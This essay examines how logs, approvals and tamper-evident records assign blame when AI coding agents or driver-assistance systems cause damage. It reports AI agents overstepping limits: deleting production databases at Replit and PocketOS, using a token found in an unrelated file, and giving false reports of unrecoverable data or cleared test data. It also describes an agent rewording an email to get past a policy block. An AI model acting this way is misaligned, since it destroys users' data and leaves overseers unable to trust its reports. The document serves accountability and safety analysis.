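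The same team then varied how the radiologist worked. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI alert about a brain bleed. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the alert showing, nearly 75 percent of participants found a failure in the duty of care. That share fell to 53 percent when the radiologist read the scan first without the alert and then again with it. The patient suffered the same injury in both cases, so participants were judging the care taken as well as the mistake.

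A driver who ignored a correct warning may face the same harsh comparison as the radiologist. Jurors should therefore learn how many false warnings the driver had received before that one, and whether it sounded early enough for the driver to act.

None of these experiments compared a cabin video with a written account of the same lapse, so their results don't show how much the footage itself adds to the blame. They are still good reason for courts to show the video at normal speed, alongside the road view and the system's warnings, and to ask what an attentive operator could have done. Cabin video can show where the operator's eyes and hands were, and it can disprove a false account of those seconds. To judge whether the operator could have prevented the crash, courts need the road footage, the vehicle data and evidence on human response times.

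## What an AI agent's log proves about who caused the damage

Nobody usually films a programmer supervising an AI agent, so a dispute over a deleted database depends mostly on the agent log. Viewers of cabin video have to infer what the operator noticed, whereas a log can contain the exact command that did the damage and the second it ran. But the command alone rarely shows whose mistake it was.

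### What the log has to contain

To separate the operator's actions from the agent's, an investigator needs nine things:

| What the log should hold | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| The operator's instruction and any standing rules, word for word | Whether the operator asked for the action |
| The files, web pages and messages the agent had read | Whether something misled the agent, and who wrote it |
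| The model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same system |
| The agent's permissions and passwords | Who made the action possible |
| Each tool call with its arguments, such as the name of the database | What the agent did |
| The approval request as the operator saw it | What the operator could have known |
| The answer, who or what gave it, and how long it took | Whether a person had time to read the request |
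| The result of each call | What damage the command caused |
| The agent's report afterwards | Whether the operator learned of the damage in time to limit it |

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, say that existing records of AI agents often omit or barely describe approvals, retries and handoffs between agents. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it.

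### Eight lines about a deleted database

Consider an invented case. A programmer at an online shop is working with an agent, and the log of the session reads as follows:

| Line | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Programmer asks the agent to clear out the old test data and rerun the tests |
| 2 | 14:02:18 | Agent reads the project's configuration file |
| 3 | 14:02:24 | Agent runs the tests, and three fail |
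| 4 | 14:02:41 | Agent requests approval to run a command |
| 5 | 14:02:43 | Programmer clicks "approve" |
| 6 | 14:02:44 | Agent runs a command that deletes the database "orders-main" |
| 7 | 14:02:47 | Database server confirms the deletion |
| 8 | 14:03:05 | Agent reports that it has cleared the test data |

The database "orders-main" was the shop's production database, the live one that held its customers' orders.

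The shop might blame the programmer, who approved the deletion after two seconds. Whether that is fair depends on the text on the programmer's screen, which line 4 doesn't include. If the request showed the full command, with the name of the database, the programmer had a warning and ignored it. If it showed only "Clear test data?", reading it carefully would not have helped.

The programmer might blame the agent, since the instruction mentioned only test data. Judging that claim requires the contents of the configuration file in line 2, which the log omits. If the file listed "orders-main" as the test database, the agent acted on a false label that someone at the shop had written. If the file identified it as the live database, the agent's mistake is much harder to excuse, and so is the maker's decision to let it run such commands.

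Both of them might blame whoever gave the agent the power to delete live data. The log doesn't record which password the agent used, what else that password allowed, or who issued it. If the programmer had pasted an administrator's password into the project, the blame would fall on the programmer. If the shop gave every agent the same access as the person using it, the shop made the accident possible.

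The approval text would be the most useful evidence for deciding whether the programmer or the agent was responsible. If it did say "Clear test data?", the case against the programmer would mostly disappear, and the next question would be whether the agent or the maker's software wrote that summary. The permissions are a separate matter, because whoever granted them could have prevented the deletion regardless of what the programmer and the agent did. The false report in line 8 may add to the maker's share of responsibility. If the programmer believed it and discovered the loss a week later, after the shop had overwritten its last good backup, the report caused part of the damage.

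### What an approval proves

Figures from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, suggest that the click in line 5 is far from proof that a person had checked the command, though an employer might treat it as such.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't in itself show carelessness. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, partway through coding work, saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

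The testers were not working on their own projects, so programmers who could lose a real database may be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, since it was explaining why it wanted to replace these requests with an automated check. But even if programmers on real projects rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

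An approval is therefore weak evidence that the operator read the command. It is also weak evidence that the operator was unusually careless, because 910 of the 1,053 testers did the same thing. A court could still decide that approving commands unread is negligent, however common it is. But a maker that has published such figures can hardly claim it expected people to read every request. An injured company could use those figures much as the Key Largo plaintiffs used the driver's Autopilot strikeouts.

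People seem to pay attention when an approval request gives them more to think about. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, so an approved plan is better evidence of oversight than an approved command.

Sometimes nobody approved the specific action that caused the damage. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that in practice let the agent run almost any command. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share rises as they gain experience. A log entry marked "approved" could mean that the operator clicked a moment earlier, or wrote a rule months ago and forgot about it.

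In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In one experiment, the check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. When it lets one through, the operator's only decision may have been to leave the default setting on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it could cite that advice against an operator, much as a carmaker can cite the driver's duty to watch the road.

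### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, posted that Replit's AI agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. He had been building an app with the agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions.

The public evidence came mostly from Lemkin, who posted what TechTarget calls apparent screenshots of his chat with the agent. In them the agent admitted to "a catastrophic error in judgment" and told him that it could not restore the database. LatestLY reproduces his next post, in which he reported that the rollback had worked after all.

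Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed the agent's false statement. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up the answer or not known how recovery worked. A record of what the agent had read could help determine which. The Stack quotes Replit documentation stating that a rollback covers database changes, but SaaStr says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on the subject. If so, the agent presented a guess as a fact, and Replit had given it no way to check.

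The documentation also stated that a rollback reverses the "AI conversation context". An operator who restores lost data with a rollback may therefore erase part of the evidence of how the data was lost, and should save a copy of the conversation first.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He did not blame Lemkin. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was then using the same database for previews, testing and production, so an agent meant only to develop the app could reach the live data. Masad promised to separate the databases, and Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database. Replit responded by changing what the agent could reach, which supports the view that permissions were a large part of the problem.

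### Amazon, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, suffered a 13-hour interruption to one of its services. The Decoder reports that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed the operator, replying in a February 2026 statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

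The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Hart (2026) explains in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. Those permissions explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion as the fix.

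Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. The permissions would have allowed that, but an engineer with the same access might have made a small repair and left the environment alone. To test Amazon's argument, an outsider would need the engineers' instruction, the agent's commands and any approvals. An employee quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* said that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", in which case there may have been no approvals.

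Amazon has published no logs. It wrote an internal report on the outage but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never released it. Amazon made the agent, employed the operator and kept the evidence, and blaming the operator's settings protected a product it sells. Its account may still be correct. The outage was limited to a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions, and Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems, which fits a failure of access controls. But the public has only Amazon's description and the conflicting one from four anonymous insiders.

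### PocketOS, April 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on 24 April in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatch in the login details. In an unrelated file, it found an access token, which works like a password for programs. It used the token to delete the production database with a single command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Crane says this took nine seconds.

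Crane published the command, and so did Railway in Abdelwahab's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two sides therefore agree on what the agent did, whereas nobody outside Amazon can establish what Kiro did.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane says that he created it to manage web addresses, that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data, and that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project, but that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". To divide the blame, an investigator would want to see the screen on which Crane created the token. A log that begins with the agent's session would not include it.

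Railway's system handled the request like any other with a valid token, so its log may not show whether a person or an agent sent it. Cursor's session log should show which it was, along with everything the agent had read. Crane quoted the agent's later explanation but did not publish the full session.

As with Replit, the first account of what was lost was wrong. He believed that the recent backups had gone too, and restored a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data and explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

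Anthropic had described similar behaviour about a month earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, which gives examples from its internal incident log. In one, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic adds that it had documented such overeager behaviour in its safety report on Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. That makes it hard for Anthropic to call the deletion unforeseeable, and it weakens any claim of surprise by Cursor, which built a product on the model.

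### The agent's own explanation

Crane treats the agent's explanation as a confession. When he asked why it had deleted the database, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had broken its own rules. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, The Verge advised taking the details "with a grain of salt" because some of them came from the chatbot.

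A person's confession carries weight because the person remembers what happened and usually has something to lose by admitting it. An AI agent has nothing to lose and no recording of the process that produced its command. It generates an explanation from the text of the conversation, which by then includes the disaster and the operator's question about it. If Crane had asked how Railway's poor design caused the loss, the agent might well have given an equally fluent explanation that blamed Railway. The Replit agent made a false statement about recovery along with its confession.

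An investigator can still check parts of such an explanation. Cursor's log should show whether Crane had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The word "guessed" makes the deletion sound like an honest mistake, but no log of commands can confirm that the agent guessed.

Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it writes afterward, since the outcome can't influence it, but it can still be a persuasive excuse. For this reason, Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's messages, which could lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the check did worse on a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The set is small, and Anthropic thinks the check may do better without the extra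 material partly because a shorter text is easier to read.

With the user's messages taken out as well, the check missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This suggests that an investigator should start with the user's instruction and the agent's commands, and read the agent's explanation only after forming a view. The investigator will also need the tool output that Anthropic leaves out of the check. Anthropic acknowledges that without this output, the check can't determine whether an agent looked up the number of the job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

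### Whether agents keep good enough logs

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions a log must meet before anyone can fairly judge what an agent did. An investigator must be able to reconstruct each action from the log, and it must cover all of the work, including failed attempts and approvals. It must contain enough to show whether the agent followed the rules, and it must identify everyone in the chain of responsibility, from the user to the outside service that carried out the command. Finally, it must have some protection against later changes.

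Their most useful point is that checking a log against a rule can have three results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log doesn't show which. If the rule depends on a field missing from the relevant entries, the result is always the third, however many other events the log contains. Suppose the online shop has a rule that an agent may delete a database only after a person has seen the database's name and agreed. The eight-line log can't show whether the agent broke that rule, because it doesn't record what the programmer saw.

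None of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues compare meets all five conditions, and only two offer any protection against undetected changes. The researchers also cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds involved tools that don't check what the model sends them before accepting it.

These security problems are only indirect evidence about logs. The researchers argue that a tool that accepts unchecked input can't produce a trustworthy record. That seems too strong, since a tool can run a dangerous command and still record it accurately. The scan is stronger evidence that these projects let agents do risky things than that they fail to record them. It also covered no commercial products.

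The results on speed are more encouraging. The researchers tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules and makes a signed record of the call, its arguments, the decision and the output. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than 24 milliseconds in 99 percent of cases. An agent that made 1,000 calls would lose only about eight seconds in total, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds for a single response. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but it also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls.

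Delay is therefore a poor reason not to record what an agent does. The test did not measure what companies would pay to store the records or have people read them. The same research group built Aegis and the scanning tool. Aegis recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it, so its records would not always identify who started the work.

When several agents share a task and the log is missing, the text they wrote may still help. One method hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82 to 87 percent of text fragments to the right agent. But someone has to add the signal in advance, and it shows which agent wrote a passage, not who approved the command that followed.

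### Tracing an agent to its owner

In the cases so far, everyone knew whose agent it was, but the victim of a stranger's agent may not. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the evidence is split between parties that cannot easily match their records. The victim can see what the agent did but not which account it belongs to. The company that hosts the agent's AI model has logs linked to accounts, but it sees only the text going in and out of the model and has no quick way to find the right session.

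One cited example is a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its tests. It only became clear that OpenAI's agent was responsible once the two investigations connected.

Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plant a distinctive marker for the agent to read, for instance an invented reference code in a customer service message. The body then asks the company hosting the model to search its logs from a narrow period for that code. A match identifies the session and the account.

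An operator who wants to hide could filter out or rewrite anything that looks like a code. For such cases, the researchers use features such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call, which the operator can't remove without also removing information the agent needs for its task. They report near-perfect detection with simple codes when the operator isn't trying to hide, and say the subtler markers survive attempts at evasion.

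The method works only while the agent is still reading new material, so it suits a long scam or a persistent intruder better than a deletion that takes nine seconds. It doesn't work on agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. A match identifies only an account, which a whole company may share or a thief may have used. Even when a match leads to the right operator, someone still has to establish what that person asked for and approved.

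It also requires the company that hosts the model to search its logs honestly. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the host and the operator, so it would have been searching for evidence against itself.

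## Whether a record can be protected from the party that keeps it

A company that searches its own logs may have changed them first, and whoever receives the result usually can't tell. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since at least the 1990s. Their usual answer is a tamper-evident record, built so that others can detect later changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

### Hashes and chains

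The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to the data. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or an hour of video.

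A log becomes a chain when each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value that everyone knows. The last hash therefore depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose the maker of the agent that deleted the online shop's "orders-main" keeps a shorter log of four entries. An employee of the maker later rewrites the second entry so that the programmer appears to have approved deleting "orders-main" rather than test data. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters.

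| i | Original entry | Original hash | Hash after the change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes a clean-up | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | Programmer approves deleting test data | b71c | 6e03 |
| 3 | Agent deletes "orders-main" | 08de | d9f7 |
| 4 | Programmer reports that the orders are gone | c452 | 15ab |

If the employee changes the words but not the hashes, anyone who recalculates h(2) gets 6e03 instead of the stored b71c. Correcting h(2) moves the mismatch to h(3), and correcting h(3) moves it to h(4).

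But the employee can recalculate all three. The new chain is then as consistent as the old one, and an outsider who sees only the new one can't tell that another existed. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format for AI agents, estimates that preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that speed, a keeper could rebuild a day's log of 10,000 records in about a second. A chain on its own can therefore reveal accidental damage and clumsy edits, but not a full rebuild by a keeper who controls all of it.

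### Signatures

A digital signature shows who vouched for an entry. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. But if the maker signs every entry with its own key, an employee who falsifies an entry may be able to sign the false version too.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a signed and chained log for AI agents. It detected every kind of edit they tried, from a changed timestamp to a forged signature, but missed entries deleted from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that anyone holding the organisation's signing key could build a different history that passes every check.

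Signatures help more when each party signs its own entries. If only the programmer holds the key that signs approvals, the maker can delete entry 2 but can't reword it. The signature has to cover the text the programmer saw, or the maker could attach a genuine approval to a different request.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and protects old log entries from someone who later takes over the machine. Their conference paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* gives the steps. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere share a secret starting key. After using a key to authenticate an entry, the machine hashes that key to get the next one, then erases the old key. An intruder who arrives after entry 100 finds only key 101 and can't calculate key 100 from it. The trusted computer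 still has the starting key, so it can calculate all the others and check the whole log.

This could protect a car's log from a driver who tampers with it after a crash. It offers less protection against a maker that has controlled the car's software from the start and could have kept a copy of every key. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing can protect entries written after an intruder takes control, and that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing deletion requires something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

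### Lodging a hash with an outsider

Someone other than the keeper has to hold the latest hash, or the keeper can rebuild the whole chain unnoticed. Suppose the maker's system sends c452, the original h(4), to an insurer when the session ends. If the maker produces a log ending in 15ab months later, the insurer can compare the two hashes and detect the change. The same comparison would reveal a log with the last entry cut off, which the test by Nguyen and Husain missed. The insurer stores only 32 bytes per session and can't read the session from them.

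The protection begins only when the outside party receives the hash. A maker that submits one hash an hour has up to an hour to rewrite the record of events, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Sharif estimates that a timestamp from an outside authority takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. That delay is too long for every entry in a busy log but acceptable before a command that deletes a database.

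A keeper could also maintain two logs and give one to the insurer and the other to a regulator. Both would look sound until the insurer and the regulator compared hashes. Schneier and Kelsey suggest making this harder by having machines record one another's latest hashes in their own logs, so that a rewritten log would no longer match the hashes in the others.

### Tree-shaped logs

Someone checking an early entry in a hash chain of a million entries against the final hash may have to recalculate the hashes of almost all the others. They would also see those entries, including other customers' data.

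A tree-shaped log avoids both problems. It hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, covers everything. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the keeper supplies the entry, the hash a, and the combined hash H(c, d). The checker hashes the entry to get b, combines it with a, combines the result with H(c, d), and compares the answer with the root that the outsider holds. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for one entry among a million contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

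Crosby and Wallach (2009) worked out how to use such trees for tamper-evident logs. According to *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), they showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. A similarly short proof can show that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it. Public logs already work this way for billions of the certificates that identify secure websites.

In a dispute, the maker of an AI system could use a Merkle tree to prove that its log contains an approval without revealing other customers' sessions. But the maker still chooses which entries to show, and proof that one entry exists doesn't rule out another that changes its meaning.

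### Mutual receipts

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) deals with networks of computers whose owners don't trust one another. When computer A sends B a message, A logs it and attaches a signed statement of the entry's sequence number and hash. B logs the message too and returns a signed statement of its own. Each then holds signed evidence that the other logged the message. If B later produces a log that doesn't match its signed statement, A can prove that B tampered with it.

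In the Key Largo case, an ordinary upload confirmation was enough to show that Tesla had a copy of the crash data. A signed receipt containing a hash of the data would also have made any later change to that copy detectable.

B might keep one log for A and another for C. To prevent this, other computers act as witnesses. They collect B's signed statements and require B to produce a single log consistent with all of them. They also run a correct copy of B's software on the inputs in the log and compare its outputs with the logged ones.

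Haeberlen and colleagues prove that if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest one, their system eventually detects the fault and ties it irrefutably to a faulty computer. They also prove that an honest computer can always defend itself against a false accusation. Because a slow network can look like a refusal to answer, the system treats a silent computer as suspect only until it responds.

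The guarantees assume that nobody can forge signatures, that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and that every dishonest computer has at least one honest witness. They also don't cover false inputs. In the researchers' example, a faulty weather station could report a light breeze as a gale, and its log would show nothing wrong.

Mutual receipts also protect a record only if the two parties have different interests. A car and its maker's servers may run software from the same company, so receipts between them add little protection unless someone else gets a copy.

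### Protecting an innocent party from a false record

PeerReview's witnesses need a correct copy of the software to compare against, but no such copy exists for an AI agent's judgement. *Audita* (Du and Chen, August 2026) extends the guarantee against false accusation to groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors.

In this system, every command is a signed message that identifies its author, the earlier messages it responds to, and its intended effect. A recorder seals batches of messages in a tree-shaped log and publishes the root. After an accident, the system assesses whether each party helped cause the harm and whether it breached a duty registered in advance. To test causation, the system reruns events without the party's message. A party scores 1 if removing its message alone would have prevented the harm. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, their authors score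 one half each.

The system finds a party culpable only if it both contributed to the harm and breached a duty. The main theorem states that any such finding must rest on the accused's own signed conduct or on its failure to send a required message. A party that did its registered duty therefore can't be found culpable, whatever the others do. The proof relies on limiting the test for a breach to the accused's own messages and omissions and the messages it had received. Conspirators can't forge the accused's signature. If they delete one of its messages, the message's hash remains in the sealed batch, so the deletion doesn't look like a failure to send it.

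Conspirators can still make an innocent party a genuine cause of harm. One of them can program an agent to issue a dangerous command only after receiving an ordinary message from the victim, so the accident would not have happened without it. Du and Chen staged 600 such attacks. The victim's causation score rose to 1 every time, but the system never found the victim culpable. In 450 trials with forged entries, using an unsigned copy of the log led to a false finding against an innocent party every time, while the verdict based on the signed log never changed. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, the system blamed nobody. Language models asked to judge the same accidents always named a culprit, even when the prompt allowed "none" as an answer.

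The theorem assumes that investigators can rerun everything exactly, that all influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. When the researchers moved 31 percent of the coordination outside the recorded channel, 15.7 percent of the responsibility became invisible, though the system still blamed no innocent party in 1,200 runs.

The need for exact reruns is the biggest obstacle in a dispute between an operator and a maker. Many agents run on company-hosted models that outsiders can't rerun exactly, which leaves only statistical evidence. Rerunning the agent can show what would have happened without the programmer's approval, but not whether the programmer would have refused a clearer request, because a person can't be rerun.

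Culpability also depends heavily on who writes the duties, and signatures can't settle which duties are fair. Changing only the registered duties, with the facts of causation held fixed, reversed the finding on culpability in 69.8 percent of cases. Suppose a maker registers a duty never to approve a command that deletes live data. A programmer who clicks through a vague request is then culpable, but would not be if the duty applied only when the request named the database.

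Du and Chen also prove that no test that uses only the record can both clear every party that follows its duties and catch every harmful wrong answer, because a party can follow the rules and still make an honest mistake. Their evidence comes from a simulated factory and from agents solving school mathematics problems. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of the system identified the responsible agent 40.8 percent of the time, no better than the 41 to 51 percent achieved by language models acting as judges. The theorem is persuasive under its own assumptions, but they do not closely match the conditions at PocketOS or Amazon.

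### Two proposals for agent logs

Zhang, an independent researcher, argues in *Right to History* (February 2026) that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what an AI agent does on their own hardware. Operators would then have evidence without having to ask the agent's maker for it.

Zhang built a program called PunkGo to put the principle into practice. Every action must pass through the program, which checks the agent's permissions, can hold risky actions for a person's approval, and records the result in a tree-shaped log. It handles about 400 actions a second, with a median delay of less than 1.3 milliseconds. In a log of 10,000 entries, the proof for one entry takes 448 bytes, or 14 hashes.

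PunkGo protects the log from the agent but not from the computer's owner. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full administrative control could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. An operator who relied on such a log would be asking the maker to trust an interested party, so the same problem arises with the roles reversed. Zhang leaves the remedies (secure hardware and storing the tree's root elsewhere) to future work.

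The Agent Audit Trail, by Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI, proposes a common log format. The version revised on 19 August 2026 requires a hash chain but makes signatures and outside timestamps optional, so a keeper could still easily rewrite a log that meets only the minimum requirements. The revision recommends that a component independent of the agent write the log wherever an outside authority has certified the agent's identity.

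The revision also requires a log to record a refused decision before the action could have run, because an entry written afterwards can't show that any check existed at the time. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, any action that changes outside data must be recorded beforehand and should be recorded again afterwards. These rules improve the evidence in disputes over approvals, but the recorder can only claim that an entry was made before the action unless an outside timestamp or another party's record proves it.

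For privacy, the format stores hashes of an agent's inputs and commands and forbids the raw text. An investigator therefore couldn't tell from the log alone that a command included the name "orders-main". Someone would have to keep the original command elsewhere, and the hash would then prove that nobody had changed it.

The format is one company's proposal, not an adopted standard. Sharif submitted it as an Internet-Draft, a working document, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The organisation's page for the March version lists it as an individual submission. The August version expires in February 2027 unless he renews it, and according to its own text, others should cite it only as "work in progress".

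### What a sealed record can still get wrong

All these methods protect a record from later changes, but they don't ensure that it was accurate when it was made. A car that fails to detect a truck can log an empty road and seal that log. An agent can mistake live data for test data, delete it, and sign a report that it cleared test data. Secure hardware can make deliberate falsification harder by keeping the signing key from the people who run the system and checking that approved software is writing the log, but it can't correct a sensor's error or an agent's mistake. To find those errors, an investigator needs a second source, such as a roadside camera or the database server's own log.

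Sequence numbers can reveal missing entries in a record. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* points out that if an agent's log contains entries 0 and 2, entry 1 is missing. A closing marker shows whether the end is missing too. The same numbering would reveal a gap in a car's data, but not that the entries hold too little. Even if Ford had numbered and sealed the two seconds of data from the Philadelphia crash, investigators would still have had only two seconds. Numbering also wouldn't have added the missing approval text to the shop's log.

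An event that the recorder never registered gets no number. A car's event data recorder may not save anything when the car hits a pedestrian, and an agent may send a command by a route that its logging software doesn't monitor. An outside recorder helps most with this problem. If every command to a database has to pass through a gateway that another company runs, the agent can't delete anything without leaving an entry there. A car can't wait for an outside computer before it brakes, but it can send regular signals to one, so that an unexplained gap in the signals before a crash is at least visible.

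Finally, a keeper can refuse to hand over a sound record. If Amazon had lodged a hash of its agent's log in December 2025, outsiders could be sure a log existed and that Amazon couldn't later substitute another, but they couldn't read it. The same would be true of a collision snapshot on a carmaker's servers. Secure hardware and sequence numbers don't prevent a refusal. To get around one, an outsider has to hold the whole record, perhaps encrypted, with a court controlling the key.

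## Who gains from keeping or losing the record

Whether a party produces a record, withholds it or lets it disappear depends partly on what that party would lose in each case. A small model, with all its numbers invented for illustration, shows how these losses compare.

A car on driver assistance injures a pedestrian, who is entitled to $10 million, the loss L. The maker pays all of L if the record shows that the system was at fault, and the operator pays all of it if the record shows that the operator was. If the record is missing, the court makes the maker pay a share s, here one third, and the operator pays the rest. A maker that deletes the record is caught with probability d = 0.2, and then also pays a penalty P.

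When the system was at fault, deleting the record pays if

sL + dP < L

Deleting the record saves the maker $6.67 million, with a one-in-five chance of incurring the penalty. The penalty therefore has to exceed about $33 million to deter deletion, more than three times what the pedestrian is owed. In the Key Largo case, where the judge found negligence but not deliberate destruction, Tesla had to pay some of the plaintiffs' costs.

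Better detection would reduce the penalty needed. If outside copies and upload receipts raised d to 0.8, a penalty of $8.3 million would be enough. Courts could also raise s. If they treated a missing record as proof against its keeper (s = 1), the maker would owe $10 million with or without the record. The maker would then gain nothing by deleting the record, even if nobody found out, so no penalty would be needed.

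Before any crash, the maker also chooses whether to record at all. Suppose the system is at fault in 20 percent of crashes and the operator in the rest. The average cost per crash is:

| Maker's policy | Maker pays | Operator pays |
|---|---|---|
| Records and always produces the record | $2 million | $8 million |
| Fits no recorder | $3.33 million | $6.67 million |
| Records, but deletes undetected when the system was at fault | $0.67 million | $9.33 million |

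Honest recording is cheaper for this maker than having no recorder, because the record clears it in four crashes out of five. Having no recorder becomes cheaper if the system causes more than a third of crashes, because paying a third of the cost of every crash is then cheaper than paying in full for the ones it causes. The makers with the worst systems therefore have the most reason not to record, and a legal duty to fit a recorder matters most for them.

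A duty to disclose records does not help if no records exist. *Ec515 Module13*, a set of economics teaching notes, describes the general version of this problem, in which sellers who must disclose whatever they learn about their product have no incentive to learn about it.

### The operator's incentives

In the model, any amount one party avoids paying falls on the other. An operator who was at fault owes $10 million if the record survives and $6.67 million if it doesn't, so losing it saves $3.33 million. With the same chance of detection, deterring the operator would take a penalty of about $17 million, which hardly any individual could pay. Operators also have fewer opportunities to get rid of records, because they can destroy a dashcam's memory card or wipe an agent log on their own computer but can't reach a copy on the maker's servers.

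Switching off the cabin camera before the trip is safer than deleting the video afterwards, because there is no video to destroy. The operator in the table would prefer this, since having no record costs $1.33 million less per crash than having an honest one. A careful operator would prefer to keep the camera on, because anyone who expects to be at fault in fewer than two thirds of crashes gains from a record, as long as it also covers the system.

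It would be unfair to infer much from a camera that was off, since plenty of people dislike being filmed.

Insurance weakens the financial motive, because the operator's insurer usually pays the victim, but it doesn't protect the operator from prison. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a criminal court can't simply presume that a missing recording showed guilt, so its absence generally helps the defendant. The driver in Katy let investigators download his car's data, and prosecutors then used it against him, so other drivers may decide to refuse. The experiments with radiologists suggest that a record of a correct warning could make an operator's position even worse.

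### When silence counts as bad news

The model's weakest assumption is that courts keep charging one third regardless of how makers behave. If a court knew that a maker deleted only the records that showed system fault, every missing record would prove fault, and the court should charge the full $10 million.

Economists worked out this reasoning for sellers who know more than their customers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes that can each hold 100. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If the box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number, even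 when it is low.

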